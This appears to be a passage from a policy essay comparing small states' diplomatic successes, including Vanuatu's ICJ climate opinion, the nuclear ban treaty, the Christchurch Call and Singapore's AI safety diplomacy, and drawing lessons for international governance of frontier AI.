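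The Marshall Islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, built the High Ambition Coalition around the Paris talks. It grew to more than 100 countries, including the United States (Common Dreams, 2021). The Paris Agreement commits governments to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The United States and other rich countries also won a decision ruling out liability or compensation under the agreement's article on climate damage (the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*). Each country sets its own target, so the temperature goal did not oblige any government to make a particular cut.

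The 1.5°C goal changed later rules. The UN's climate science panel reported in 2018 that holding warming to 1.5°C would require net zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050, and many governments adopted that date. New Zealand wrote the goal into its climate law in 2019. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024, and AOSIS itself warned in a submission to the UN climate talks of a sustained breach of 1.5°C by the 2030s.

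### Vanuatu's court case

The decision taken in Paris ruled out claims under that agreement but left open whether older international law gave the islands a claim. In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu began urging Pacific governments to take the question to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN Backs Landmark ICJ Climate Crisis Ruling Defying US and Petrostates*. Vanuatu's government took up the campaign in 2021. In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion, and no great power called for a vote.

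At the hearings, the United States and China argued that the climate treaties already set out what states must do. In July 2025 the judges unanimously went further, finding that general international law also requires states to take great care to prevent serious harm across borders, that this can include regulating private companies, and that a state in breach may owe compensation. According to IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action*, they also treated 1.5°C as the Paris Agreement's main agreed goal, giving the islands' target more legal weight than it had in 2015.

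The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change is not binding, so Vanuatu asked the UN General Assembly to endorse it. The US State Department told its embassies that the draft resolution "could pose a major threat to US industry", and the US government urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw it, according to Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* (2026). Vanuatu persisted with a core group of twelve other countries, listed in the Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Three of them, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore, later helped launch the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

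The resolution passed in May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran were among those voting against, as IISD's *UN Initiates Follow Up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* reported. But negotiators had removed a register of climate damage to win support. The Secretary-General must now write a follow-up report without extra money and "without implying any determination of responsibility", limits that Climate Rights International criticized in *UN* (2026).

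The ICJ's climate opinion has achieved less in climate negotiations than in national courts. *What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case* (Tabak, 2026) describes how Saudi Arabia treated any mention of the opinion as a "red line" at the UN climate conference in November 2025, and the conference's final decision left it out. Tabak also blames poor coordination within governments, whose lawyers on the case often had not briefed their climate negotiators.

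Judges in national courts, where the United States has no veto, have been more receptive. In January 2026 a Dutch court cited the opinion when it ordered the Netherlands to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change. The Dutch government has appealed, even though it belonged to Vanuatu's core group. In June a Paris court relied on the opinion when it ordered the oil company TotalEnergies to include the emissions from burning its products among the risks it must plan for, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026).

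The General Assembly could similarly ask the Court what a state must do to stop its AI developers from causing serious harm abroad, even if the United States objected. The answer would be less certain than it was for climate, where the judges could rely on decades of scientific reports and treaties. The UN's scientific panel on AI has so far produced one preliminary report. National courts are also harder to use for AI. A French court can bind TotalEnergies because the company is French, but the most important AI cases would have to succeed in American or Chinese courts.

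### A ban without the nuclear powers

Ireland returned to the issue of nuclear weapons in 2016, when it joined Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa in proposing talks on a complete ban. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against, and Singapore abstained. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, members may not develop, possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. The ban on hosting ruled out existing NATO arrangements, the subject Aiken had carefully avoided in 1961.

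None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and the treaty has not removed any warheads. All nine states boycotted its first review conference, which ended in early December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The treaty has 75 parties, including New Zealand, whose own nuclear-free law is thirty years older.

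Supporters see other effects. Just before and during the conference, Britain opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France widened its compensation law. Melissa Parke, who heads the main campaign for the ban, said both governments knew this was a key issue for the meeting. The timing suggests the conference may have influenced them, but both countries' test veterans had campaigned for decades. The members also agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by testing with offers of help, which could benefit the Marshall Islands, Kiribati and French Polynesia.

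A treaty can also change the behaviour of states that stay outside it. The United States never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, but for years it followed many of the treaty's rules. In 2025, five members that border Russia or its ally Belarus, including Finland, felt threatened and began leaving the treaty. An AI treaty without the leading AI states could similarly make some practices look disreputable, but it would have the least influence when governments were most afraid of falling behind.

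### The Christchurch Call

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. The company removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted governments and companies to commit to keeping such material off the internet. Two months after the attack they launched the Christchurch Call in Paris, with the support of seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight technology companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter.

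The United States declined at first, citing free speech, and joined in 2021 under President Biden. American companies signed up without waiting for their government. They had been badly embarrassed, and the Call's promises looked mild compared with a law Australia had passed within three weeks of the attack. Under that law, a platform that was slow to remove such videos could be fined up to 10 percent of its yearly turnover.

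The companies kept some of those promises. They turned their joint counter-terrorism forum into an independent organisation with its own staff, and set up a procedure for alerting each other when an attacker broadcasts a killing. The procedure was tested in May 2022, when a gunman in Buffalo, New York, broadcast his attack on Twitch. Twitch cut off the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, whereas Facebook had not stopped the Christchurch video before it ended. But somebody had saved a copy, which people watched more than three million times on another site before it was removed. Twitch and Facebook are different services, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the Call.

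The Christchurch Call has no penalties, and a company's commitment can weaken when its owner changes. Twitter dismissed much of its moderation staff after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. In 2024 New Zealand and France handed the work to a non-profit foundation.

New Zealand, the United States and several companies later paid for software that lets outside researchers study how a platform recommends content without seeing users' private data. Researchers tried it on LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. The project is directly relevant to AI safety because AI evaluators also need to examine systems whose owners do not want to hand them over.

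### Singapore's AI diplomacy

Singapore has tried to get rivals to agree on research, which is easier than getting them to agree on rules. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 AI researchers from eleven countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also identifies research, such as ways to verify a model's behaviour, that competitors could share without giving away an advantage.

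The Consensus shows that a small state can get American and Chinese experts to write a text together. The participants did not speak for their governments, and they did not commit anyone to spending money or delaying a release. Only a joint research project, or a test that both sides used, would show that the Consensus had changed what developers do.

The AI Playbook for Small States, which Singapore launched with Rwanda in September 2024, is meant for small governments themselves. It collects their experience of using and governing AI with few specialists, little data and not much money. Singapore developed it through the digital arm of the Forum of Small States, a group Singapore founded in 1992. The playbook gives small states no power over frontier AI developers, but a Pacific ministry turning the region's AI principles into working rules could borrow from it.

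Singapore has had more effect on regional rules. The ten governments of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a voluntary guide to AI governance in February 2024, at a meeting that Singapore hosted and chaired. Much of the guide follows Singapore's own framework for businesses. Singapore's neighbours had few competing drafts, and accepting the guide placed no obligations on them.

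### What the successes had in common

The cases differ most in whether a great power had a reason to agree:

| Case | Goal | Source of expertise | Legal route | Great power's reason to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Stop the spread of the bomb | Diplomats who stayed with the subject for years | UN resolution, then a treaty | Fewer nuclear rivals |
| AOSIS | One temperature limit | Commissioned science | Review, then a treaty | No fixed cuts and no liability |
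| Vanuatu | One legal question | Law students and international lawyers | Court opinion | None by 2026 |
| Nuclear ban | Outlaw the bomb completely | Campaigners and research on its effects | Treaty | None |
| Christchurch Call | Remove one kind of content | Officials who had handled the attack | None | None until 2021, though companies had one |
| Singapore Consensus | Agree on research priorities | Scientists from both leading AI states | None | No obligations |

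The nuclear ban had a clear goal, expert support and a proper legal form, but the nuclear-armed states had no reason to give up their weapons. Expertise and good drafting evidently cannot make up for that, but they do help a small state to be ready when a great power's interests change, as Ireland was in 1961.

Vanuatu is a partial exception, because it got results despite American opposition by using courts that did not need US consent. Those results are still small. The Dutch order is under appeal, and TotalEnergies has to rewrite a plan but does not have to produce less oil.

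These cases are also famous because they produced results, so judging by them alone would greatly overstate small states' influence. Most small-state proposals disappear, or take so long that their first sponsors have left office. In 1991, Vanuatu, on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), proposed an insurance pool, paid for by rich countries, to cover losses from rising seas. Governments did not agree to create a fund for climate damage until 2022.

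### How AI differs

The successful campaigns were slow. Ireland needed ten years to get from Aiken's first proposal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, AOSIS needed seven to get from its first study to the Paris Agreement, and Vanuatu's students needed six to get an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. Such delays would matter more for AI. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, the rate Epoch AI estimated, it will fall by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years. A rule for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, proposed now and agreed ten years later, would then not cover equally capable models trained with about 3 × 10^21.

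The Christchurch Call took only two months to negotiate because it was voluntary and the companies it asked to act helped to write it. Small states could agree on a voluntary AI practice as quickly while a treaty or court case goes ahead, but they would have to expect it to be weak.

Private companies control frontier models, whereas Aiken had to persuade governments that owned their weapons. A company can agree to something its government rejects, as Facebook and Google did in 2019, but its government can also defend it from foreign rules. Small states are strongest in the General Assembly, and developers don't need a vote there to choose their safeguards. Governments have also moved from formal organisations towards looser networks and clubs, according to FIIA's *Alternative Ways of Global Governance*. A small state needs an invitation to join a club.

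Compliance is harder to check too. Inspectors can weigh uranium, scientists can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, and anyone can see whether a video is still online. A dangerous ability in an AI model may not show up in testing, and the model can be copied in minutes. Ireland could leave inspection in the preamble of its 1961 resolution and rely on later negotiators, who seven years later required non-nuclear states to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI rule that put off inspection for that long would be unenforceable for several generations of models.

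These differences make some requests more likely to succeed than others. A duty to warn other states about an escaped model or a dangerous discovery is narrow, has a precedent in the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, and is close to what Washington and Beijing already discuss. It is promising by Long's three questions, particularly because Americans disagree about how much to restrain AI. A limit on training is much further from present American policy and looks more like the nuclear ban.

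### Tests in 2027

In 2027, small states will be able to propose rules at the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York and at the Geneva summit. Researchers could list every proposal at the start, including those that later fail, and record who made it first and what the American and Chinese governments thought of it at the time. Two years later, they could check which proposals had reached a final text and which had led a developer to do something it was not already doing.

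If only ideas that Washington and Beijing already favoured survived, that would suggest wider participation adds signatures without changing results. The evidence would count strongly against Leicht if a small state proposed a duty that one of the two had opposed, and American or Chinese developers later carried it out. Most results would probably fall in between, as Ireland's did, with a small state supplying the wording for something the great powers were coming to want. Interviews with the negotiators could help separate the small state's influence from that of the great powers, especially if researchers spoke to them before the outcome was known.

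The incident-reporting pilot that Singapore's prime minister suggested in October could show sooner whether a small state can change what a frontier developer does. Singapore will have done so if a developer joins the pilot and reports near misses from its internal tests, which few governments can now require.
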